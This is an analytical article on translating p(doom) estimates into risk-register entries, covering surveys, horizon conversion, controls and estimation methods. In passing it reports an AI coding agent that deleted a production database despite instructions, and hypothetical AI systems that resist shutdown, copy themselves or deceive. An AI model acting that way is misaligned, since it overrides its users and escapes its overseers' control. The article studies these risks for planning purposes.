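Kauk doubts that the models' estimates are independent judgements. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and their training data probably contained the published results. A register that listed a 10% estimate from an expert survey and a 10% estimate from AI models as separate evidence would probably count some of the same opinions twice. The estimate also depends on the model. The typical estimate was 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to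 capability.

### The figures side by side

"Extinction or disempowerment" in this table is short for the full phrase in AI Impacts' question. A dash means the question set no time limit or condition.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general wording, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | – | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
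| Same survey, control wording | 661 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | – | – | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Same survey, 100-year wording | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | – | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Same survey, overall impact | 2,704 AI researchers | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Long run | High-level machine intelligence exists | Median 5%, mean 9% |
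| AI Impacts, December 2024, as Portfolio reports it | AI researchers (1,489 across three wordings) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | – | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Karger and colleagues, tournament, 2022 | Domain experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | – | Median 3% |
| Same tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | – | Median 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues, public survey | College graduates answering in percentages | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | – | Median 5% |
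| Same authors, other format | College graduates answering "1 in X" after examples | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | – | Median 1 in 15 million |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a book talk | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | Development largely unimpeded | Median 50% before, 70% after |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | – | Median 10.0%, mean 10.2% |

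Four rows have a median of 5%, three for AI and one for extinction from any cause. These matching figures do not show that four groups agreed, because the questions differed. Averaging the medians would mix different outcomes, periods and assumptions, so the result would not answer any of the questions.

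## Which event and which period does the number cover?

A manager cannot use any of these figures as the probability of a different event. Converting a figure to a different period is sometimes possible, but it requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time.

### Extinction and the outcomes people confuse with it

People who discuss p(doom) often switch between four outcomes without saying so.

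| Outcome | What it means | Do people survive? | Can they recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | No | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | People never regain the power to shape their future | Yes | No |
| Civilisational collapse | Government, industry and trade break down | Some do | Perhaps |
| Loss of control | AI systems act outside anyone's control, and control is hard or impossible to regain | It depends | It depends |

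"Existential catastrophe" covers extinction, but also permanent disempowerment and any collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could eventually recover, and existential if humanity never could. One of the existential outcomes it lists is a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

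Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so if the chance of existential catastrophe is 5%, the chance of extinction is at most 5%. But it could be much lower, and someone who expects an AI takeover to leave people alive could put it close to zero.

Loss of control doesn't fit into this ranking because it might lead to any of the other outcomes or to none. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library explained that the impact would depend on the system's powers and objectives. Terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen could also cause extinction without loss of control, so neither the probability of loss of control nor the probability of extinction limits the other.

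In the 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT), the same people gave much higher probabilities for an AI catastrophe than for extinction caused by AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the experts' median probability by 2100 was 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A manager who entered the catastrophe figure in a row about extinction would record four times the experts' estimate for extinction, or more than five times the superforecasters'.

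Such a mix-up can also make two groups seem further apart than they are. A commenter on that summary contrasted the 2.13% with a 25% estimate from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. Samotsvety's figure was for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe happened before sufficiently advanced AI existed. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity in five years, so the two figures are compatible in principle. The groups probably do disagree, since the gap is more than tenfold, but nobody can tell by how much until they answer the same question.

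### The event before extinction

Extinction is a consequence of many possible events, some of which have nothing to do with AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's experts gave a median of 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100, twice their figure for AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists bioterrorism, climate change and nuclear winter as other possible causes. It also argues that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so even the AI part of the total could come from more than one kind of system.

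Grey and Segerie divide AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. In a register, these might become three events:

- Someone uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it.
- An AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, spreads to computers outside its developer's control and resists attempts to shut it down.
- Companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer take them back.

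Any of these could conceivably end in extinction. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help mainly with the pathogen, and better computer security would do little about gradual dependence, so an organisation couldn't tell from a single 5% for all three which measure to fund. It also couldn't simply add up three separate estimates, because Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine several causes.

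### What counts as loss of control

An organisation that chose loss of control as the event that comes before extinction would first have to define the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reviewed definitions and found no consensus. Definitions from other industries were little help. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

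Stix and colleagues looked most closely at two definitions that a wide range of experts helped write. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control involves people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report restricts it to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

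An organisation could enter a likelihood near 100% under the Code's definition, read literally, and a very low one under the Report's. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after its users had told it not to change anything. This meets the Code's literal definition because the users couldn't reliably direct the system, but not the Report's, because they regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters intended such a broad reading, since the Code treats loss of control as a risk with a significant impact on the whole EU market. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) does use a broad reading, under which a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards is technically a loss-of-control event.

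Stix and colleagues then searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how AI could cause a harmful outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions from policy documents. They found 40, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 scenarios ended in extinction. The others were two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

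From these results they derived three bands:

| Band | Harm | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited and easy to contain; under about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Severe and difficult to contain, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US national risk assessment. Stix and colleagues say none of the boundaries are exact.

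A third of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues counted end in extinction. They were counting what people had written about, and did not estimate how likely a loss of control would be to kill everyone. They point out that extinction may be over-represented because its harm is unusually simple to calculate. They suggest that future researchers might record the event immediately before extinction instead, which is also what a risk register needs.

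The bands that Stix and colleagues use are hard to match with the AI Impacts survey, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. They left disempowerment out of their review because it was too uncertain. Their summary describes strict loss of control as extinction, but their main text sets the boundary at existential catastrophe, which normally includes disempowerment. A manager therefore couldn't be confident that a survey respondent's 5% was the probability of strict loss of control.

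Loss of control may not have a date. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts the older idea of a threshold, where a system is either under human control or not, with a gradual loss through drift and dependency. Stix and colleagues also warn that it may be difficult to identify when people lost control. But a likelihood in a risk register has to refer to an event that either happens within the period or doesn't. The UK government uses a separate method for continuous, long-term risks, including the evolving impact of AI. To assign a likelihood to gradual loss of control, an organisation would have to pick an observable marker, such as the first year in which no person could overrule the AI systems that run an electricity grid.

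### Converting a long horizon to five years

Even if a probability and a risk register both refer to extinction, they may cover different periods. The tournament experts' 3% covers the period to 2100, whereas Britain's national register assesses non-malicious risks over five years. The simplest conversion assumes that the chance of extinction is the same every year.

Let $P$ be the probability over the long horizon of $T$ years, and let $h$ be the chance of extinction in any one year, provided that it hasn't already happened. Humanity survives each year with probability $1-h$. To survive all $T$ years it has to do this $T$ times in a row, so:

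$$(1-h)^T = 1-P$$

Taking the $T$-th root gives the chance of surviving a single year:

$$1-h = (1-P)^{1/T}$$

The chance of surviving the register's shorter window of $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$. The probability $p$ of extinction within that window is whatever remains:

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{t/T}$$

The forecasters gave their answers in 2022, which makes $T$ 78 years. For the experts' 3%:

$$p = 1-0.97^{5/78} \approx 0.00195$$

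This is 0.195%. When probabilities are this small, a simple proportion is nearly as good: five seventy-eighths of 3% is 0.192%.

The table converts several of the published figures in the same way and scores them on the national register's scale.

| Estimate | Event | $T$ in years | Chance within five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, tournament experts | Extinction from AI | 78 | 0.195% | 1 |
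| 0.38%, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 78 | 0.024% | 1 |
| 12%, tournament experts | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 78 | 0.82% | 2 |
| 5%, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 | 0.26% | 2 |
| 10%, Evan Hubinger's minimum | Extinction from AI | 10 | 5.1% | 4 |
| 5%, the bare row | Not stated | Not stated | Cannot be converted | None |

If a manager entered the researchers' 5% without converting it, the figure would be almost twenty times too high. It would lie on the boundary between scores of 3 and 4 instead of scoring 2, and the risk would move up the ranking.

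The choice of start year can also change the score. The experts' 0.195% is just below the 0.2% boundary, but someone who found the 3% in 2026 and spread it over the 74 years left until 2100 would get 0.206%, which scores 2. The correct start year is 2022, unless the experts have since repeated their forecast.

The register uses a two-year window for malicious risks, which would presumably include an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Over two years, the researchers' 5% in 100 years becomes 0.10%, and the score drops from 2 to 1. The right window for harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it is less clear, since AI can change as quickly as malicious threats do.

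The bare row's 5% can't be converted, because without a time horizon there is no $T$. A very large $T$ can't stand in for "ever", because the formula assumes a constant yearly chance, and any constant chance above zero makes extinction almost certain eventually. The total chance can stay at 5% for all time only if the yearly chance eventually falls towards zero.

### Why the yearly chance is unlikely to be constant

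Even when a figure has a time horizon, its score depends on the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. A 3% probability by 2100 does not specify how the risk is spread over the years. Suppose half of it falls within one five-year window, perhaps because that is when companies first build AI systems that can outwit their developers. The entry for that window should be 1.5%, which scores 3, while the other windows would average about 0.1% and score 1. Spreading the risk evenly would give every window a score of 1, so the register would not show the period of higher risk.

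The superforecasters evidently thought almost all the danger lay after 2030, rather than expecting a constant yearly chance. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%. Spreading their 0.38% evenly from 2022 to 2100 would give about 0.039% for the first eight years, nearly 400 times as high. They stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, so their 2030 figure does not reflect anything AI developers have done since.

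A constant rate is easier to defend for natural hazards than for AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives a rough upper estimate of 1% for natural extinction in the next century, because nature has changed little in 10,000 years and hasn't wiped out humanity in that time. This reasoning depends on the next century being much like the previous 100 centuries. We can't assume that about AI, because its capabilities, uses and safeguards are all changing.

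Much of the risk probably depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a comparably transformative effect, would arrive by 2070. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by then. If the condition multiplied the risk by exactly four, futures with AGI by 2070 would make up 13% of the possibilities but contain about half of the danger. (This is only a rough calculation, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

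The danger may rise some time after high-level machine intelligence first appears. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. A forecaster who linked extinction to that acceleration would place much of the risk some years after high-level machine intelligence arrived.

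The yearly chance might later fall if researchers learned how to make advanced AI reliably safe, but Apollo Research is more pessimistic. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a serious loss of control. The online summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), argues that even solving alignment would not rule out every malfunction, and compares each change in the systems or their permissions to another "roll of the dice". On this view, the danger would last as long as the vulnerability did, but would vary with each change.

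### An event that can happen only once

A yearly rate is misleading for extinction even when the arithmetic is correct. The experts' 3% by 2100 works out at about 0.039% a year, which a manager used to flood risks might describe as "once in 2,560 years". For a river, that means the average gap between floods, which engineers can compare with records. Extinction can happen only once, so it has no average gap.

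People may also multiply an annual rate by the number of years. If a river has a 5% chance of flooding each year, it will flood 1.5 times in 30 years on average, which is useful for budgeting repairs. The same multiplication for extinction gives 150%, which is meaningless. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of extinction within 30 years would be about 79%.

The delay between the cause of extinction and its completion also matters. Suppose that people irreversibly lost control of AI in 2029 and died out in 2050. A register for 2027 to 2031 could correctly list extinction as having almost no chance of happening in that period, even though the last chance to prevent it fell within those years. A register that listed loss of control as its event would have placed the risk in the period when people could still prevent it.

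## Is it the risk before or after controls, and who could change it?

People who state a p(doom) are usually predicting what will happen, including whatever governments and companies may yet do about AI. Most stated probabilities therefore describe neither the inherent risk, without controls, nor the residual risk, with the present ones. As Grey and Segerie explain, each estimate reflects somebody's view of how well governance will work, how difficult alignment is and how soon advanced AI will arrive. A researcher who expects an effective treaty in 2030 has already lowered their estimate to account for it, although no such treaty exists.

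*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a single extinction probability can be informative if its assumptions about deployment are clear. It adds that estimates may disagree because people assume different safeguards and institutions. AI Impacts' question didn't specify either, so each respondent had to make their own assumptions. The Harvard survey is a partial exception because it told its audience to assume "largely unimpeded" development.

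*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places controls in the identification stage of risk management, alongside events and consequences, so an organisation would list them before it estimated a likelihood. A manager who starts from a published percentage reverses this order and can easily count controls twice. Suppose the manager enters 5% as the inherent risk, decides that regulation will halve it, and enters 2.5% as the residual risk. If the people who estimated 5% also expected regulation, the 2.5% is too low.

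### How different beliefs produce the same 5%

Suppose that the world will end up with one of several control regimes, $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on, which don't overlap and cover every possibility. If $E$ is extinction caused by AI, its overall probability is:

$$P(E) = \sum_i P(c_i)\,P(E \mid c_i)$$

In words, take the chance of each regime, multiply it by the chance of extinction under that regime, and add up the results. Here are three invented researchers who consider only two regimes, strong controls and weak ones:

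| Researcher | Chance of strong controls | Extinction risk if strong | Extinction risk if weak | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 1% | 11% | 5% |
| Ben | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Carla | 90% | 1% | 41% | 5% |

Anna's figure is $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 11\% = 0.6\% + 4.4\% = 5\%$. All three would give a survey the same answer, but they would give a government very different advice. If a campaign raised the chance of strong controls from 60% to 90%, Anna's estimate would fall to 2%, while Ben's would stay at 5%. Ben may believe that advanced AI would get round any controls, or that the danger comes from something controls don't affect. Carla fears the technology most but also has the most confidence in governments, so her estimate is 5% too.

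For Anna, 5% would be wrong in both the before-controls and after-controls columns of a risk register, because she puts the risk at more than 10% under weak controls and 1% under strong ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that people with the same number "may have wildly different models", and that one wants "action-conditional doom", the chance of doom given a particular course of action. The post itself recommends giving at least two figures: the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and techniques, and the risk all things considered. The first depends on how hard the problem is, and the second also depends on how competently people deal with it.

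The first figure sounds like an inherent risk, but a commenter on the post pointed out that a figure that assumes present techniques could greatly overstate the danger, because whoever builds superintelligence will use the techniques available then, which may be safer. The benefits agency can estimate the risk without its generator because it knows what its data centre would be like without one. Nobody knows as well what advanced AI would be like without controls, because some safety methods are part of how developers build the systems.

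Readers also can't work backwards from a published figure to the beliefs behind it. The survey's 5% is one number, and even the two-regime version of the equation has three unknowns. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) down differently, into four component probabilities. It reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had asked experts for any of them, so it uses rough guesses.

### Why worlds with controls may look more dangerous

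Even if somebody asked experts for both conditional figures, the difference between them might not be the effect of the controls. Suppose the benefits agency installs generators only at sites where the power supply is poor. Those sites might then have more shutdowns than the others, even though every generator prevents some.

The same could happen with AI if governments adopted strong controls only after alarming signs. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI turns out to be treacherous or manageable, and that strong controls halve the risk in both cases:

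| Type of AI | Risk with weak controls | Risk with strong controls | Chance that governments adopt strong controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Manageable | 2% | 1% | 10% |

Risk is 11% with weak controls everywhere and 5.5% with strong controls everywhere, so strong controls halve it. Comparing the average risk in the worlds that have strong controls (9.1%) with the average in those that have weak controls (3.8%) would wrongly suggest that controls more than double the risk. These averages are misleading because AI is treacherous in most of the worlds with strong controls and manageable in most of the worlds with weak ones.

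An expert can also overestimate how much controls reduce the risk. Governments that adopt strong controls early may be more competent in general, with better emergency planning and calmer relations with rival powers. An expert picturing a world with strong controls might include those advantages and attribute their effects to the controls.

An expert could take "What is the risk with strong controls?" to mean either the risk if we learned that governments had adopted such controls, or the risk if they adopted them and nothing else changed. An organisation deciding whether to act needs the second figure.

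### How a forecast can change the risk

A published forecast can also influence the controls that it tries to predict. Take Anna's figures for the two regimes, and suppose that politicians respond to the headline number, so that each percentage point in the forecast adds 12 points to the chance of strong controls:

| Published forecast | Chance of strong controls | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | 8.6% |
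| 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 8% | 96% | 1.4% |

Only the 5% forecast matches the risk. The 2% forecast reassures people and makes them careless, so it proves too low. The 8% forecast frightens people into a response that brings the risk well below 8%. Yet it does the most good, and anyone who later criticised it as alarmist would have overlooked its effect.

People might also react in the opposite way. If a high forecast convinced them that disaster was inevitable, they might give up on controls, or AI developers might hurry to build the technology before their rivals. Suppose the chance of strong controls started at 100% and fell by 8 percentage points for each percentage point of risk in the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 8% would then leave a 36% chance of strong controls and a risk of 7.4%, so publishing it would have made it nearly accurate.

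A single respondent can reasonably ignore this problem, because one answer among more than a thousand has almost no effect. The problem matters more for the published median, since a government might act on it. A risk register exists to prompt action, and if that action reduces the risk, the recorded likelihood becomes out of date. The agency can handle this by entering 3%, renting a standby site and then entering a new figure, because the 3% was tied to a stated set of controls.

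### A survey that specified the controls

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did ask about controls. The 10% figure in NDTV's article came from their panel. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study in September, October and November 2025. Participants saw the group's answers and one another's reasons, and 214 completed all three rounds.

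The study covered 24 risks over five years, and people estimated harm only for risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 experts for each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and did this twice:

- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks.
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

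Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five, and it was still at least 5% for all of them. These are some of the paired figures:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
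| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI systems that can do things such as deceive people, develop weapons or copy themselves, and that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The 21.5% is the chance that those abilities cause catastrophic harm, not just that someone builds a system with them.

These pairs are much more useful to a risk manager than a p(doom). The business-as-usual column corresponds quite closely to the residual risk under existing controls, and the other column to the risk after treatment. For dangerous capabilities, the panel thought treatment would remove 9.5 points, or a little under half of the risk. The study has no figure for inherent risk, because neither scenario removes existing controls.

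Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly because they thought a more specific description, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number that meant little to them. As a result, one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law. They also say they can't tell why the largest reductions were mostly for the largest risks. The experts may have thought those risks were easier to treat, or the higher starting figures may have had more room to fall. The second explanation doesn't explain every case, since the figure for competitive dynamics started lower than the one for dangerous capabilities but fell by more than half.

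According to the paper, the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so nobody has checked that events such experts rate at 20% happen about 20% of the time. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because some participants volunteered and each rated the risks in their own field.

The most serious obstacle to using the figures in the bare row is the threshold. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people (about one person in 8,000), cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage in another area, such as democracy or privacy. AI could therefore cause a catastrophe in this sense without killing anyone. Extinction also falls within the top level, but the study has no separate figure for it. The threshold may have a large effect on the estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments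 with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although those tournaments also asked different people.

Adding up the 24 percentages would not give an overall risk either, because the categories overlap.

### What a bank, a developer and a government could do

A risk owner needs the authority to manage the risk, so the bare row might have a different owner, or none, depending on whose register it is in.

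A bank can do very little to change the chance of extinction. It could restrict what AI systems may do in its payment network, or refuse to buy from developers that won't share their safety tests, but these precautions are useful mainly against smaller failures. Insurance, a common way for a bank to share a risk, would be useless because nobody would be left to claim. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation, because neither reduces the harm itself.

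If the bank kept the row, its inherent and residual ratings would be the same, since its own controls make no measurable difference. It would do better to record events that it can manage, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud, and make its head of security the owner. The Delphi panel rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors, partly because of fraud. (Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.)

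An AI developer can do more, because it decides what to build, when to release it, and what safeguards to add. But it controls only its own share of the danger. If a company's systems accounted for one of the 5 percentage points, making them perfectly safe would reduce the total to 4%. The reduction would be smaller if its customers moved to a more careless rival. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem: a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while most of the benefit goes to society.

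*The Economics of p(doom)* observed in 2025 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% and carried on developing AI. If each believed the others would continue anyway, stopping alone might not have seemed to lower the probability much, which may help explain why they carried on. An outsider could also read their behaviour as a sign that they didn't take the figures very seriously.

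A government can subject every developer in its territory to regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or transparency requirements. It has no such power over developers abroad without other governments' cooperation, so even a large country could own only part of the risk.

An average over control regimes is also least useful to a government. When Anna says there is a 60% chance of strong controls, she is partly predicting what ministers will do. A minister deciding whether to introduce those controls gains nothing from a forecast of their own decision. They need to know that Anna puts the risk at 11% without the controls and 1% with them, provided both figures estimate the effect of adopting them. A bank can more reasonably use the 5% average, because it has no say in whether the controls are adopted.

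### Who the experts thought was responsible

The Delphi panel rated how exposed seven types of actor were to each risk, and how responsible they were for addressing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so it is similar to risk ownership but broader. Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did "governance actors" for most of them. People affected by AI, such as members of the public, had exposure ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk but responsibility ratings of 2 or 3 for most. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated low on exposure and fairly low on responsibility.

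Saeri and colleagues point out that this separation is normal. In aviation, for example, passengers are the most exposed to a crash, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. But mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give them strong reasons to act, and the equivalents for AI are either new or missing.

The panel didn't identify a specific owner to enter in the register. The governance category combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, and a register that listed all of them alongside the developers would have dozens of owners. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, they can all fail to take it. They also worry that the two most responsible groups could weaken together, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and tempts them to lobby for looser rules. The panel was also rating 24 narrower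 risks, so it might have assigned responsibility for extinction differently.

Yudkowsky suggests replacing p(doom) with the question of what minimum policy would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked "Whose policy?" and whether it meant a UN treaty, American regulation or the decisions of a few people at the leading AI companies. The same commenter objected that several partial measures might be needed, and another commenter objected that a policy lowers a probability without guaranteeing anything. But anyone answering Yudkowsky's question has to decide who would carry out the policy and with what powers, while someone can state a p(doom) of 5% without considering either.

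## Can a probability be justified for an event that has never happened?

Even if the bare row also listed an event, a period, controls and an owner, the manager would still need a reason to believe the 5%. Counting past cases can't justify it, because humans have never gone extinct. But astronomers and engineers produce useful probabilities for disasters that nobody has seen, based on how often similar events have happened, models whose parts they have tested, and the judgement of people who know the subject.

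Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed the methods behind 67 published estimates. They found that every method had advantages and disadvantages and that none was best overall. Some hazards are much easier to estimate than others, and asteroids are among the easiest.

### Asteroid impacts

No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but small ones hit the Earth regularly, and scientists have observed thousands of these impacts. Larger impacts are rarer in a fairly orderly way, so scientists can extend the pattern to sizes that nobody has seen. If $N(E)$ is the number of impacts a year with an energy of at least $E$, the pattern is roughly:

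$$N(E) = N_0 \left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $N_0$ is the yearly number of impacts above some small energy $E_0$ that instruments can record, and $b$ measures how steeply the number falls as the energy rises. I use round, invented values of one impact a year of at least a kiloton and $b = 1$, which means that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. An impact of at least a billion kilotons is nine such steps up, so it would happen about once in a billion years. That happens to match the expert estimate for large impacts, about one in a billion a year, that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) cite in *Probing the Improbable*. If impacts became only eight times rarer at each step, the probability would be about one in 134 million a year, more than seven times as high.

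Scientists also need to know how big an asteroid impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) explain that researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

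The same extrapolation works badly for human behaviour, which changes in ways that the motion of asteroids does not. Terrorists acquire new weapons, for example, and governments learn to stop them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took the pattern of deaths in a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and extended it to the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data covered about three orders of magnitude, and the pattern would have to hold for another seven, over which raising the exponent by one makes the estimate ten million times smaller. The slope had also changed a great deal during the 50 years studied.

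Even the asteroid figure covers only the impact. As titotal points out, nobody has reliable data on whether people could deflect the asteroid. The historical record may also understate the risk, because people can study it only on a planet where nothing wiped out their ancestors. Beard and colleagues call this an "anthropic shadow".

### Nuclear plants

Engineers can't wait for a few hundred meltdowns before they estimate how often a reactor will melt down, so they build up the figure from the parts of the plant. Imagine a reactor that loses mains power once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The yearly frequency of a meltdown by this route is:

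$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.000002$$

The estimated probability of a meltdown is two in a million. The plant has never melted down, but power cuts and generator tests are common enough to provide good evidence for most of the inputs.

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If one in ten generator failures had a cause that disabled both, such as a flood, the chance of losing both would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 430, and the meltdown frequency would be nearly six times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

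Experience can also show that the whole model is wrong. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect about one meltdown. Cores have melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the study covered only American designs, but engineers can still learn from it.

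Multiplying probabilities doesn't help much if the inputs are untested. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on dangerous flu strains would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

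Narayanan and Kapoor argue that figures for AI-caused extinction have neither kind of support, and that governments should not base policy on them. They think nobody has a good enough reason to believe the particular numbers in circulation, though they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

Their argument starts with the reference class, the set of past events used to estimate the chance of the next one. A car insurer might use accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing different data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these involved building a superintelligent system or losing control of one. The choice of class also largely determines the estimate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years,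 which would give humans about a 0.01% chance of extinction per century. Another possible class is the other human species that once shared the planet with ours, all of which died out.

A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability, as physics partly does for asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than those in asteroid models. Even a correct date would not show whether people would then lose control of AI.

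The remaining basis is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone. In another, AI looked for resources in space, so people on Earth had less to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's. The wide spread of the answers fits their view.

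Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record in forecasting one subject doesn't justify trusting a hunch about another. If someone who was very good at calling elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check. Tournament organisers can partly get round the delay by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method that worked well in a study of Covid-19 policies. But if everyone shares the same mistake, this method rewards them for repeating it.

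### How many forecasts would expose an alarmist?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. Organisers grade forecasts with scoring rules such as the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened would get an infinite penalty.

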